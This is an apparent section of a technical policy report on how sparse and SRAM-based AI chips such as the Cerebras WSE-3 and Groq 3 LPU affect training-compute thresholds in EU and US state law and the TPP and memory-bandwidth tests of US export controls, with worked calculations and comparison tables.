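Chinese developers have a stronger reason to try unusual hardware, because US export controls limit their access to Nvidia's best chips. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, lists Huawei, Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, Cambricon and Hygon among the domestic suppliers gaining market share. Nvidia still leads in frontier training, according to the title.

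Published research leans even more towards Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, counts mentions of chips in open research on AI. It projects, from data up to June 1, 49,339 mentions in 2026, of which 44,715, or 91%, are of Nvidia chips. These figures are little evidence about secret training runs at the largest companies. But only a few thousand Cerebras wafers existed before the OpenAI contract, so a hidden frontier run on them would have needed a large part of Cerebras's total output.

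### Graphcore, Tesla and Cerebras

Graphcore was among the best-funded challengers to Nvidia in the late 2010s. Investors put in roughly $700 million and at one point valued the company at about $2.8 billion. But in 2022 it had revenue of only $2.7 million and a pre-tax loss of about $205 million. SoftBank bought it in July 2024 for an undisclosed price, which press reports put at around $600 million. Graphcore's IPU had therefore found hardly any commercial buyers by the time Finkbeiner and colleagues measured its large speed-ups on spiking networks.

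Tesla designed its own training chip, the D1, and a supercomputer called Dojo to train its driving software on video. The D1 is a distributed-memory MIMD processor with 354 independent cores, each with about 1.25 MB of SRAM. However, the cores contain matrix units, and Tesla built the chip mainly for dense work. Tesla also kept buying Nvidia GPUs, including about 50,000 H100s for a cluster in Texas. In August 2025 it closed the Dojo project, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the planned second generation a dead end. In January 2026 Musk announced that work on a third generation would restart, this time for computing in space.

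Cerebras also began by selling machines for training. Its own Cerebras-GPT models of 2023 had up to 13 billion parameters. The largest models with a clear public history on its hardware belong to the Jais family of Arabic and English models, which the Emirati company G42 and its partners developed. One Jais model has 30 billion parameters and trained on about 1.6 trillion tokens, or

$$6 \times (30 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}.$$

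That is about 3% of Europe's threshold for systemic risk. The family later grew to 70 billion parameters, but a dense model of that size would need 24 trillion training tokens to reach $10^{25}$ operations. In December 2024, Cerebras and Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, briefly trained a trillion-parameter model on one CS-3. The demonstration showed that the external memory could hold such a model, but training it fully on one machine would have taken far too long.

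### Why customers now want these machines

OpenAI's contract with Cerebras is for inference (running trained models). Xie and colleagues take its terms from Cerebras's IPO filings. OpenAI can add another 1.25 gigawatts, for a total of 2, and has lent Cerebras $1 billion. At the end of 2025, Cerebras had $24.6 billion of contracted future revenue, nearly all of it from OpenAI.

OpenAI is paying for faster text generation. A language model generates text one token at a time, and the chip has to reread the model's weights for each one. When the chip serves only a few users at once, it performs about two operations for each byte it reads. Nvidia's B200 reads about 8 trillion bytes per second from HBM, which limits it to about 16 trillion operations per second on such work, less than 1% of its dense 16-bit speed. The SRAM on Cerebras's wafer supplies 21,000 trillion bytes per second, enough to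 keep all the wafer's arithmetic units busy. OpenAI's first model on Cerebras hardware, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, generates up to 2,000 tokens per second for each user.

Spark is also a small model. According to Xie and colleagues, OpenAI made it by fine-tuning an existing 120-billion-parameter model on the outputs of GPT-5.3-Codex, which is more than ten times larger. The frontier training happened before the wafer was involved.

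A wafer's advantage in memory speed mostly disappears in training, because a GPU reuses each weight it fetches for thousands of tokens. Arithmetic is then the bottleneck, and a whole wafer does dense 16-bit arithmetic only about as fast as seven B200s.

In December 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a start-up whose processors keep model weights in SRAM, and hired much of its leadership. Press reports valued the deal at $20 billion. Groq's chips follow a schedule the compiler fixes in advance, so they are not MIMD processors that react to scattered zeros. Nvidia plans to use them alongside its GPUs to generate text. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training to inference, so the SRAM specialists may have to compete with Nvidia in inference too.

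IBM's NorthPole is another inference chip, although discussions of compute thresholds sometimes cite it. Kashif and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a server with 16 NorthPole cards ran an already trained language model with 3 billion parameters. Each card has 192 MB of SRAM, for a total of about 3 GB. At 4 bits per weight, the model needs 1.5 GB, so it fits without external memory. IBM reported less than a millisecond per token, and 72.7 times as many tokens per second per watt as the GPU with the lowest latency.

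NorthPole ran the model with 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations. Kashif and colleagues describe the GPU versions as using 16-bit weights and activations, but also label them "w4a16", the usual shorthand for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. Under either description, the GPUs used four times as many bits for activations, so part of NorthPole's lead may come from lower precision rather than chip design.

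### Training through a narrow link

The CS-3's main limits as a training machine are its 44 GB of on-wafer memory and its 150 GB/s external link. A current Nvidia GPU has far more memory and a 900 GB/s connection to the other GPUs in its system. Seven such GPUs roughly match the wafer in dense arithmetic, and their combined connections are about 40 times as fast as the wafer's external link.

Cerebras cannot easily widen the link. A chip factory prints the wafer as 84 copies of one pattern, which must be identical for the wires between them to line up. Xie and colleagues explain that adding connection circuits at the edge would mean adding them to every copy, including those in the middle, where the circuits would take space from the cores without reaching the outside.

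When a model does not fit on the wafer and its weights stream in from external memory, a training step needs every weight twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. At 2 bytes per weight, a model with $P$ parameters needs $4P$ bytes of incoming traffic, which takes at least $4P / (1.5 \times 10^{11})$ seconds. (This assumes that the gradients can leave at the same time in the other direction.) If the step covers $B$ tokens, it involves $6PB$ operations, so the highest possible speed is

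$$\frac{6PB}{4P / (1.5 \times 10^{11})} = 2.25 \times 10^{11} \times B \text{ FLOP/s}.$$

The ceiling does not depend on the size of the model, which cancels out. Adding wafers does not raise it either, because each wafer processes only a share of the tokens but still has to receive all the weights. Meta used batches of up to 16 million tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, which would give a ceiling of $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s. About 580 wafers at 40% utilisation would reach that ceiling. Meta's 16,384 H100s deliver nearly twice that throughput at the same utilisation.

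At this ceiling, a dense run would take about a month to reach the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP and almost eleven months to reach $10^{26}$. The link therefore doesn't prevent a run large enough to matter to regulators, but it would make a current frontier run very slow. Larger batches raise the ceiling, though beyond some size the model learns less from each additional token.

Zeros in the weights would raise the ceiling in tokens per second, because the external memory can send only the nonzero values and their positions. If 75% of the weights were zero, the ceiling would be somewhat less than four times as high. Zeros in the activations would not raise it, because every weight would still have to cross the link for at least one token in the batch.

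The 44 GB of memory becomes a limit before a run reaches that ceiling. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with a width of 16,384. Storing only the input to each layer for the backward pass takes about 4 MB per token, so a wafer can hold fewer than 11,000 tokens, even with nothing else in memory. But each of the 580 wafers would have to process about 28,000 tokens. The software could store fewer intermediate results and recompute the rest, but that requires extra arithmetic and another pass of the weights through the link.

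Another option is to divide the layers among the wafers and leave the weights in place, so that only activations cross the link. Cerebras serves the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 this way on four wafers. Training needs much more memory, typically about 16 bytes per parameter, because it must also store gradients and optimiser state. For 405 billion parameters that is about 6.5 TB, or the SRAM of nearly 150 wafers, not counting activations. One rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs has 20 TB of HBM.

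### What could change

The next Cerebras system, the CS-4, probably won't remove either limit. Xie and colleagues expect it to use the same wafer at higher power and clock speed, with the same 44 GB of SRAM. More ambitious plans involve bonding a second wafer to the first. A DRAM wafer would add memory, and a wafer with optical connections would let data enter and leave across the whole surface instead of only at the edge. Together, these would make the system much better suited to training. Xie and colleagues doubt the timetable, because the wafers expand as they heat up and the optical parts are sensitive to temperature. Cerebras says it wants the optical wafer for scientific computing and does not need it for language-model inference.

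Reinforcement learning could bring inference machines into training sooner. In this stage, a model generates many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour the better attempts. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6. If the program learns from every token once, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. It can take a larger share of the time because GPUs generate text inefficiently. At 10% utilisation for generation and 40% for learning, for example, generation would take 57% of the GPU time.

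A developer could run the learning on GPUs and the generation on wafers. The narrow link would then matter much less, because the wafers would need new weights only when the model changes, and refilling 44 GB takes about 0.3 seconds. The machines OpenAI is buying to serve users could also contribute to training this way.

GPUs still suit the largest models better because they provide more memory for the money. In an example from Xie and colleagues, serving DeepSeek V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, takes 24 Cerebras systems with about 1 TB of SRAM in total. They calculate that the same money would buy five Nvidia racks with about 100 TB of HBM in total. Reinforcement learning also needs speed less than a chat service does, because nobody is waiting for a particular answer and a GPU can work on many attempts in parallel. Speed matters more when a few very long attempts delay the next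 update.

Smaller models would weaken the case for GPUs. Xie and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that in less than a year, a model with 120 billion parameters would match GPT-5.5, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. At one byte per weight, such a model fits on three wafers, with some memory left for the text it is processing. If models of that size can reach frontier performance, wafers could become attractive for the generation stage of reinforcement learning well before they are practical for pre-training.

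## What a training-compute threshold records when the run is sparse

Take a language model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. If the network is dense, the six-operations rule gives

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{13} = 3 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP},$$

three times the European threshold. Now suppose that 90% of the weights are zero from the start, the pattern never changes and the machine skips every zero. The executed compute falls to about $3 \times 10^{24}$, less than a third of the threshold, while the dense-equivalent compute is still $3 \times 10^{25}$. A GPU running the same network as a dense one would multiply by all the zeros and execute the full $3 \times 10^{25}$. Two developers could therefore train identical models, and only the one with GPUs would cross the line. In California the same thing would happen to a run about ten times as large.

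### How much of the run stays dense

This developer's saving would be tenfold at most, because zeros in the weights don't reduce the work of attention, which multiplies activations by activations. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B at $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations under the six-operations rule and $4.06 \times 10^{25}$ when attention is included. A similar share of the dense total here would add about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, raising the sparse total from $3 \times 10^{24}$ to about $5 \times 10^{24}$.

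Developers may also leave some weight matrices dense to protect accuracy. In a model shaped like Llama 3.1 405B, the attention matrices hold about 18% of the parameters, and the output layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary, holds about half a percent. The input embedding is a lookup table and needs almost no arithmetic. With the attention matrices and output layer dense, the example comes to about $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the threshold.

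The gradient for the weights can matter more than either. If the developer chooses again at every step which weights to keep, as Gao and colleagues do, the program needs the whole gradient, which takes 2 operations per parameter per token. That alone adds up to $10^{25}$ operations, so this run would exceed the European threshold however many weights were zero. *When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this computation. It periodically removes the smallest weights and regrows others at random positions, so it doesn't need gradients for the missing weights.

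Many sparse models also start out dense. On the pruning schedule that Frantar and colleagues used, a run that ends with 90% of its weights at zero still executes about 44% of the operations of a dense run. *CAST* (2025) keeps its forward passes dense, and the model reaches its final sparse form only at the end of training. A developer who applied the six-operations rule to the nonzero weights of the finished model would report far too little compute.

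The table adds the same $2 \times 10^{24}$ for attention to every version of the run.

| Version of the run | Executed compute | European threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | $3.2 \times 10^{25}$ | above |
| 90% zeros in all weight matrices, fixed pattern | $5.0 \times 10^{24}$ | below |
| As above, but attention matrices and output layer dense | $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ | just below |
| 90% zeros throughout, full weight gradient at every step | $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ | above |
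| Gradual pruning to 90% zeros | $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ | above |

Zeros in the activations also lower the count of executed operations, even on ordinary GPUs. The models that Cetin and colleagues trained on H100s executed roughly 41% of the dense operations. At that ratio, a run with a dense-equivalent total of $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations would execute about $8 \times 10^{24}$. The developer could not be sure of this total beforehand, because the share of zero activations changes as the network learns. This makes the European rule harder to apply, since it requires notification once a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold.

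### The same question from the hardware side

Suppose a developer runs a hundred Cerebras WSE-3 wafers for 30 days at 40% utilisation. At the wafer's dense rating of 15.6 quadrillion operations per second, the hardware-based formula gives

$$100 \times (2.59 \times 10^{6}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{16}) \times 0.4 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{24}.$$

At the advertised rating of 125 quadrillion, it gives about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$, which is over the European line.

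The advertised rating depends on how many zeros Cerebras assumes. Xie and colleagues note that it assumed a ratio of 8 to 1 for this wafer and 10 to 1 for the previous one. With the older ratio, the same month of work would come to $1.6 \times 10^{25}$. They add that Cerebras's public marketing gives no dense figure, so a developer relying on it would find only the larger number.

The Commission's guidelines call for the hardware's "peak theoretical performance" and the average utilisation achieved, but don't specify whether the peak is dense or sparse. The omission wouldn't matter if developers measured utilisation consistently. A wafer running at 40% of its dense rating executes 6.2 quadrillion operations per second, which is 5% of its advertised rating. Either rating, multiplied by its matching utilisation, leads to the same training total of $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A developer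 gets $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ only by counting skipped operations as executed. If seven of every eight weights are zero, this count comes to 50 quadrillion operations per second, which is 40% of the advertised rating and 320% of the dense one.

The guidelines' architecture-based method supports counting executed operations. It estimates the "number of operations performed", and the six-operations rule is given only for some large dense language models. On this reading, which seems better, the hundred wafers count for $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Ignoring attention and any communication limits, they would need about 56 days to execute the sparse 500-billion-parameter model's $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and that total would still be below the threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*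 page, but they guide enforcement.

For sparse models, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only operations that involve nonzero parameters, which again means executed compute. Their study is for the Commission's Joint Research Centre but doesn't represent the Commission's position. Their advice for hardware-based estimates is less clear. In the main text, they tell developers to use the corresponding peak rating for fine-grained patterns such as Nvidia's 2:4. Nvidia's sparse rating for the H100 is 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but the chip skips half of those. A developer who multiplied that rating by a utilisation rate of 40% would count 792 trillion operations per second when the chip executed 396 trillion. In an annex, they instead tell developers to adjust the utilisation rate to reflect actual use, which gives the right executed figure.

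The study also proposes taking the harmonic mean of a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate. The two methods have usually agreed to within a factor of two on past training runs. If a developer of a sparse model obtained $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ from the hardware and $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ from the parameters, the harmonic mean would be $2.9 \times 10^{24}$, much nearer the lower figure. A regulator would learn more by asking why the estimates differed by a factor of eight than by averaging them.

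### Skipped, integer and spiking operations

A multiplication that the chip skips is hard to call an operation under any of the three laws. The definition in Article 3 of the EU AI Act requires a mathematical operation or assignment, and skipping a zero involves neither. A GPU that multiplies by zero does perform an operation, even though the result was known in advance.

The state laws also count integer operations, and sparse programs do extra integer arithmetic to work out where their nonzero values belong. If each multiply-and-add (two operations) needed one extra integer operation, the $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations in the example would become $4.5 \times 10^{24}$. There is no sign that anyone wants to count this way. Engineers normally count only matrix multiplications because everything else is negligible on a dense run, but the extra integer arithmetic may not be negligible on a sparse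 one.

A spiking network adds up weights instead of multiplying them. Under European law, whether those additions count toward the compute threshold depends on the chip's number format. If the weights are floating-point numbers, as they can be on Graphcore's IPU, each addition counts. The integer additions on Intel's Loihi count only under the state laws, including New York's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that the act's final text uses California's phrase, "integer or floating-point operations".

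New York thereby dropped its original bill's broader phrase, "computational operations". That phrase could have covered chips that compute partly with analogue circuits, such as BrainScaleS, a neuromorphic system that Kashif and colleagues discuss. The new wording may not, because adding two electric currents is arguably neither an integer nor a floating-point operation.

Kashif and colleagues also expect neuromorphic tasks to need very few FLOPs, but the number of time steps can offset much of the saving. If a tenth of the neurons fire at each step and the network runs for 100 steps, it performs about 10 additions per weight, compared with 2 operations per weight for a dense network that handles the same input in a single forward pass. Training by gradients adds a backward pass that uses ordinary numbers instead of ones and zeros, because a smooth curve replaces the firing threshold. Some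 neuromorphic chips avoid this pass by using local learning rules, which adjust each connection according to the timing of the spikes at its two ends.

In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, written for the law firm Fenwick, Harned describes a transformer design with very simple weights that replaces matrix multiplication. Researchers have scaled it to about 3 billion parameters. He cites a tenfold reduction in memory use, but replacing multiplications with additions cannot reduce the number of operations by more than about half, because matrix multiplication already includes about as many additions as multiplications.

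Erben and colleagues seem to overlook this when they discuss BitNet, a design with one-bit weights. They recommend counting the operations actually performed, then suggest that the rule's factor of 6 could fall to as little as 0.16. They get 0.16 by dividing 6 by 38.3, the ratio of energy use between the two kinds of operation. This factor would reduce the dense 500-billion-parameter model's count from $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to $8 \times 10^{23}$, although the chip would still perform at least half of the original $3 \times 10^{25}$. It also conflicts with the study's own rule that every operation counts equally at any precision.

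### Mixture-of-experts models already have this gap

GPUs have long trained models whose operation count understates their quality. For mixture-of-experts models, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the blocks that each token passes through. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured how much this lowers the count at a given level of quality. They define efficiency leverage as

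$$\text{EL} = \frac{C_{\text{dense}}}{C_{\text{MoE}}},$$

where both amounts of compute lead to the same loss. An EL of 2 means that the mixture-of-experts model needs half as much compute as a dense one.

The team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to fit a formula for EL. It then tested the formula's prediction on a new model, Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for any token. After training on the same trillion tokens, it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The six-operations rule gives three very different totals for this pair:

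| What the rule counts | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Active parameters of Ling-mini-beta | $5.1 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Parameters of the dense model it matched | $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ |
| All parameters of Ling-mini-beta | $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ |

Counting only the executed operations makes Ling-mini-beta look about seven times smaller than a dense model of the same quality, while counting every parameter makes it look almost three times larger. The larger count would put it above the $10^{23}$ threshold at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose.

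Tian and colleagues found that EL rises as the share of active blocks falls and as the compute budget grows, so it should be higher at the scale of the European threshold than in their experiments. The scaling laws for weight and activation sparsity instead predict an advantage that stays fixed as compute grows. Some designs gain less. An earlier model, DeepSeekMoE, activated 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters and performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion, 2.5 times the number it activated.

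This weakens the claim that compute thresholds work now but would fail on sparse MIMD hardware. Mixture-of-experts models are already common, and a developer who wants more capability from fewer counted operations can train one on GPUs. Unstructured sparsity would create a new problem if it increased capability per counted operation by more than mixture-of-experts does, or if it added to that gain, for instance through zeros inside each expert. Both methods remove work that a dense network does not need, so their gains may overlap.

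### Less work or less capability

The simplest argument for the lower count is that the legal threshold is a number of operations, and the machine performed fewer of them. Heim and Koessler likewise define training compute as the operations executed over the whole run. Executed compute is also the figure a cloud provider can approximate without knowing how sparse the model is.

Dense-equivalent compute is also flawed, because a developer could inflate or shrink it by representing the same connections with a larger or smaller matrix. In the four-by-four matrix from the first section, the third row contains only zeros. If an engineer deletes that row, the network loses an output that was always zero and nothing else changes. The executed compute is still 8 FLOP, but the dense-equivalent compute drops from 32 to 24 FLOP.

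However, European legislators chose compute as a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", and California's law has a similar aim. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, the yearly review must consider whether the definition still applies to models at the frontier. If a sparse model is as capable as a dense model above the threshold, even an accurate count of operations fails at its purpose when it places the sparse model below.

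The same review must also favour simple definitions that outsiders can verify and developers can apply before training. Executed compute does fairly well on simplicity and verification. Which count better serves the law's purpose depends on how well sparse models perform for the number of operations they execute.

Efficiency leverage (EL) can measure this for any kind of sparsity. If a sparse run has an EL of 1, a dense run with the same executed compute reaches the same loss, so executed compute is the correct count. If 90% of the weights are zero and EL is 10, the zeros don't reduce quality, and dense-equivalent compute is correct. When EL is between 1 and 10, executed compute is too low and dense-equivalent compute is too high. The sparse example executes $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, excluding attention, so it matches a dense model above the European threshold only if its EL exceeds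 3.3.

*The Journey Matters* (2025) supports an EL of about 1 for gradual pruning. It evaluated more than 80 combinations of pruning schedule, sparsity and training length. It found that the ordinary scaling law for dense models predicts the loss well when given the average number of parameters over the run. The executed compute is six operations times that average times the number of tokens, so a pruned run should do about as well as a dense run with the same executed compute on the same data. This agrees with the small savings that Frantar and colleagues found at 50% and 75% sparsity.

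Wu and colleagues report a much larger advantage when training data is limited. They trained models on between 520 million and 2.6 billion distinct tokens for up to 16 passes, keeping the share of zeros constant within each run. Repeated data becomes less useful with each pass, and they express this as an effective amount of data,

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right),$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $R$ the number of repeats and $R^{*}$ a fitted constant. For dense networks $R^{*}$ is 4.4, so 16 passes are worth about 5.3 passes over fresh data. At 50% sparsity it is about 6.9, and the same 16 passes are worth about 7.1. At the sparsity that saves the most compute, the sparse models matched dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer training operations, counting only those on nonzero weights.

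| Evidence | EL | Dense compute that would match the example |
|---|---|---|
| *The Journey Matters*, gradual pruning | about 1 | $3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Frantar and colleagues, 87.5% zeros, if fixing the pattern from the start cost no accuracy | 2.63 | $7.9 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Wu and colleagues, repeated data | 8 to 10 | $2.4$ to $3.0 \times 10^{25}$ |

With ample data, then, the example belongs below the European threshold, where executed compute puts it, but with scarce data it may belong above. The experiments by Wu and colleagues used only about $10^{20}$ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold, and part of the advantage probably arises because dense networks make poor use of data they have seen many times. But scarce data could become normal for frontier developers. Wu and colleagues cite estimates that the data used for pre-training has grown about fourfold a year,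 while the supply of high-quality human text grows by about 3%.

If large sparse runs confirmed an EL of 8 to 10, the Commission could lower the threshold or change how developers count. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. They were concerned that tens of models would soon pass a threshold set with 2023 technology in mind, which is a reason to raise it rather than lower it.

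## What the export formulas give for sparse and SRAM-based chips

Export controls apply to the chip rather than the training run, and they always rate it by its dense speed. If a chip skips zeros, this rating can only understate its speed on sparse work. The error matters to regulators if it is large enough to leave a useful training chip outside the controls.

### The WSE-3 worked in full

The WSE-3's dense 16-bit speed is an eighth of the advertised 125 quadrillion operations per second, by the ratio that Xie and colleagues give. That makes 15.625 quadrillion, or 7,812.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second:

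$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times 7{,}812.5 \times 16 = 250{,}000$$

This is 52 times the 4,800 at which ECCN 3A090 applies whatever the density. The wafer has an area of 46,225 square millimetres, which gives

$$\text{performance density} = \frac{250{,}000}{46{,}225} \approx 5.4.$$

That density is below the 5.92 in paragraph a.2, but at this TPP the wafer needs a licence whatever its density, even though the formula ignores its ability to skip zeros. Its TPP is also almost 12 times the 21,000 ceiling for case-by-case review, so an application to ship one to China faces a presumption of denial. Using the advertised speed would raise the TPP to 2,000,000 without changing either result.

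The dense speed is slightly uncertain. xpu.pub's *Cerebras WSE-3 Targets the Biggest AI Models with Twice WSE-2’s FP16 Performance* puts the allowance for sparsity at tenfold, which would make the TPP 200,000 and the density 4.3. The previous wafer's ratio was also tenfold, so the tenfold estimate seems more likely. The legal status is the same under either estimate.

The density is low partly because about half of the wafer is SRAM, which counts towards the area, unlike a GPU's HBM stacks. Counting only the half that holds the cores would raise the density to 10.8, still below the H100's 19.4. The core design also lowers the density, because Cerebras uses a mesh of small vector engines, whereas most competitors use large matrix units that fit more arithmetic into each square millimetre, according to xpu.pub.

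The wafer far exceeds the threshold because of its size. It repeats one pattern 84 times, and a single copy would have a TPP of about 2,980 at the same density of 5.4. If sold as a separate chip, that copy would fall under paragraph b, and an exporter might be able to ship it after notifying the bureau.

Size matters again under the November 2026 rule on remote access, because 48 wafers reach the limit of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. So do about 758 H100s, and on dense work the two groups have the same peak speed. If all the advertised sparsity were usable, the wafers would match far more GPUs:

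$$\frac{48 \times 125{,}000}{989} \approx 6{,}070 \text{ H100s}$$

At 40% utilisation, that many H100s would reach Europe's $10^{25}$ operations in about seven weeks, compared with nearly 13 months for 758.

However, in the scaling law by Frantar and colleagues, a network with seven of every eight weights at zero performs like a dense network with only 2.63 times as many weights as the sparse one has nonzeros. By that measure, the 48 wafers would do the work of about 2,000 H100s, assuming that a developer could fix the zeros from the start without losing accuracy. Only the small experiments by Wu and colleagues, in which the models trained on the same data many times, support an advantage near the full eightfold. The limit is therefore probably too loose for wafers by a factor of two or three at most, before counting any losses from the slow link between them.

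### Eight chips compared

The newest SRAM-based chip is the Groq 3 LPU, which Nvidia sells for generating text. Nvidia gives 9.6 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for a tray of eight, or 1.2 quadrillion per chip, so the TPP is 9,600. *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (ServeTheHome, 2026) gives 315 quadrillion for a rack of 256 chips, which works out to a slightly higher TPP of 9,840. Nvidia gives no die area, but SemiAnalysis describes the die as near the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure (858 square millimetres). Since the die can't exceed that limit, its density is at least 11.2.

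For the remaining chips, the speeds and areas come from their manufacturers. Graphcore gives 250 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the GC200, the IPU used in the spiking experiments, and 350 trillion for its successor, Bow. Tesla gives 362 trillion for the D1. IBM gives about 200 trillion 8-bit operations for NorthPole. The closest figure for Loihi 2, Intel's current neuromorphic chip, is for Hala Point, a 1,152-chip system that performs up to 20 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 17 trillion per chip. In Intel's test network, about 90% of the weights were zero and about 10% of the neurons were active, so the per-chip figure is an upper limit on Loihi 2's dense speed.

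| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Status under 3A090 | Specifications from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 250,000 | 46,225 | 5.4 | 150 at most | a.1, above the 21,000 ceiling | Xie and colleagues |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 | a.1 | Nvidia's datasheet |
| Groq 3 LPU | 9,600 | 858 at most | 11.2 or more | 2,500 at most | a.1 | Nvidia; area from SemiAnalysis |
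| Tesla D1 | 5,800 | 645 | 9.0 | 0 | a.1 | Tesla |
| Graphcore Bow | 5,600 | 823 | 6.8 | 0 | a.1 | Graphcore |
| Graphcore GC200 | 4,000 | 823 | 4.9 | 0 | b.1 and b.2 | Graphcore |
| IBM NorthPole | 1,600 | 800 | 2.0 | 0 | outside | IBM |
| Intel Loihi 2 | 140 at most | 31 | 4.5 at most | 0 | outside | Intel |

A zero in the DRAM column means the chip has no DRAM of its own. The chip may still access memory elsewhere in the system through links that an exporter would report as interconnect.

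The dense-only rule matters little for these chips. Only the H100 would be treated differently if the formula used the maker's highest sparse figure. Its TPP would then be about 31,700, above the ceiling for case-by-case review. The wafer exceeds every threshold whether the figure is dense or sparse. Loihi 2 is below every threshold even with Intel's sparse figure, and the other makers' ratings in the table include no speedup from skipping zeros.

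Small changes in dense speed matter more to a chip's classification. Bow uses the same processor design as the GC200, but a second piece of silicon bonded to it improves the power supply and lets it run at a higher clock speed. The higher speed puts Bow in paragraph a, while the GC200 is in paragraph b, even though both chips handle scattered zeros in the same way.

The rating also depends on what counts as one chip. Tesla packaged 25 D1s as a "training tile". One D1 is well below the 21,000 ceiling, but if the bureau treated the tile as a single device, the tile's TPP would be about 145,000.

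NorthPole has a TPP of almost exactly 1,600, where density starts to matter. Its density of 2.0 keeps it outside every row of the entry, whether its TPP falls just above or just below 1,600. SpiNNaker2, a neuromorphic chip with 152 small Arm cores, has a TPP below 50. Its transistors are planar, so none of its die counts as applicable area and the density formula would divide by zero, but density doesn't matter at such a low TPP.

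Chips covered by the entry face licence requirements beyond China. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule restored these requirements for several groups of countries, which include the United Arab Emirates, home of Cerebras's partner G42. The rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments.

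### A memory limit that reads zero

The January 2026 rule's limit of 6,500 GB/s on DRAM bandwidth is a reasonable check on how fast a GPU can generate text, because a GPU keeps its weights in HBM. A chip that keeps its weights in SRAM can generate text without any DRAM traffic.

The Federal Register's definition of DRAM bandwidth excludes SRAM traffic, so the 21 million GB/s that the WSE-3's cores can read from their own SRAM doesn't count, even though it is more than 3,000 times the limit. Only the 150 GB/s link to external memory could count, and an exporter could instead report it as interconnect bandwidth, which has no limit.

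The same gap applies to much smaller chips. According to Kashif and colleagues, NorthPole reads 13,000 GB/s from its SRAM, twice the DRAM limit. Nvidia gives the Groq 3 LPU's SRAM bandwidth as 150,000 GB/s, about 31 times the HBM bandwidth of the H200, one of the two chips the rule names as qualifying. The LPU can reach DRAM only through other components in its tray. Its chip-to-chip links carry 2,500 GB/s in total, counting both directions, so it would pass the memory test even if those links carried only DRAM traffic.

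The gap has no practical effect for the whole wafer, because its TPP is far above the ceiling. But a strip of seven copies of the pattern, a twelfth of the wafer, would have a TPP of about 20,800, just under the ceiling. Its DRAM bandwidth could be zero, so it would pass both numerical tests, even though its SRAM would supply 1.75 million GB/s, about 365 times the H200's bandwidth. That SRAM would hold only 3.7 GB, and there is no sign that Cerebras plans to sell such a strip.

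The missing memory figure weakens the rule mainly as a limit on running models. Arithmetic speed usually limits training, and TPP measures that speed for dense work. For training, the omission matters mainly in the generation stage of reinforcement learning.

### The other conditions for China

Among the SRAM chips that need a licence, the Groq 3 LPU is the most plausible candidate for case-by-case review. The Information, a technology news site, reported in August 2026 that Nvidia planned to ship a version to Chinese customers by the end of the year. It also reported that Nvidia had left the silicon unchanged, because it already fell within US export rules, and had rewritten the software so that the LPU could work with processors available in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*. Nvidia called the report incorrect and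 told Tom's Hardware that it had no LPU sales in China and no China-specific LPU planned.

The LPU is below both ceilings without modification, which supports the report on one point. But "within the rules" can only mean eligible for review. The chip is at twice the 4,800 threshold, so it still needs a licence, and several other conditions could block it.

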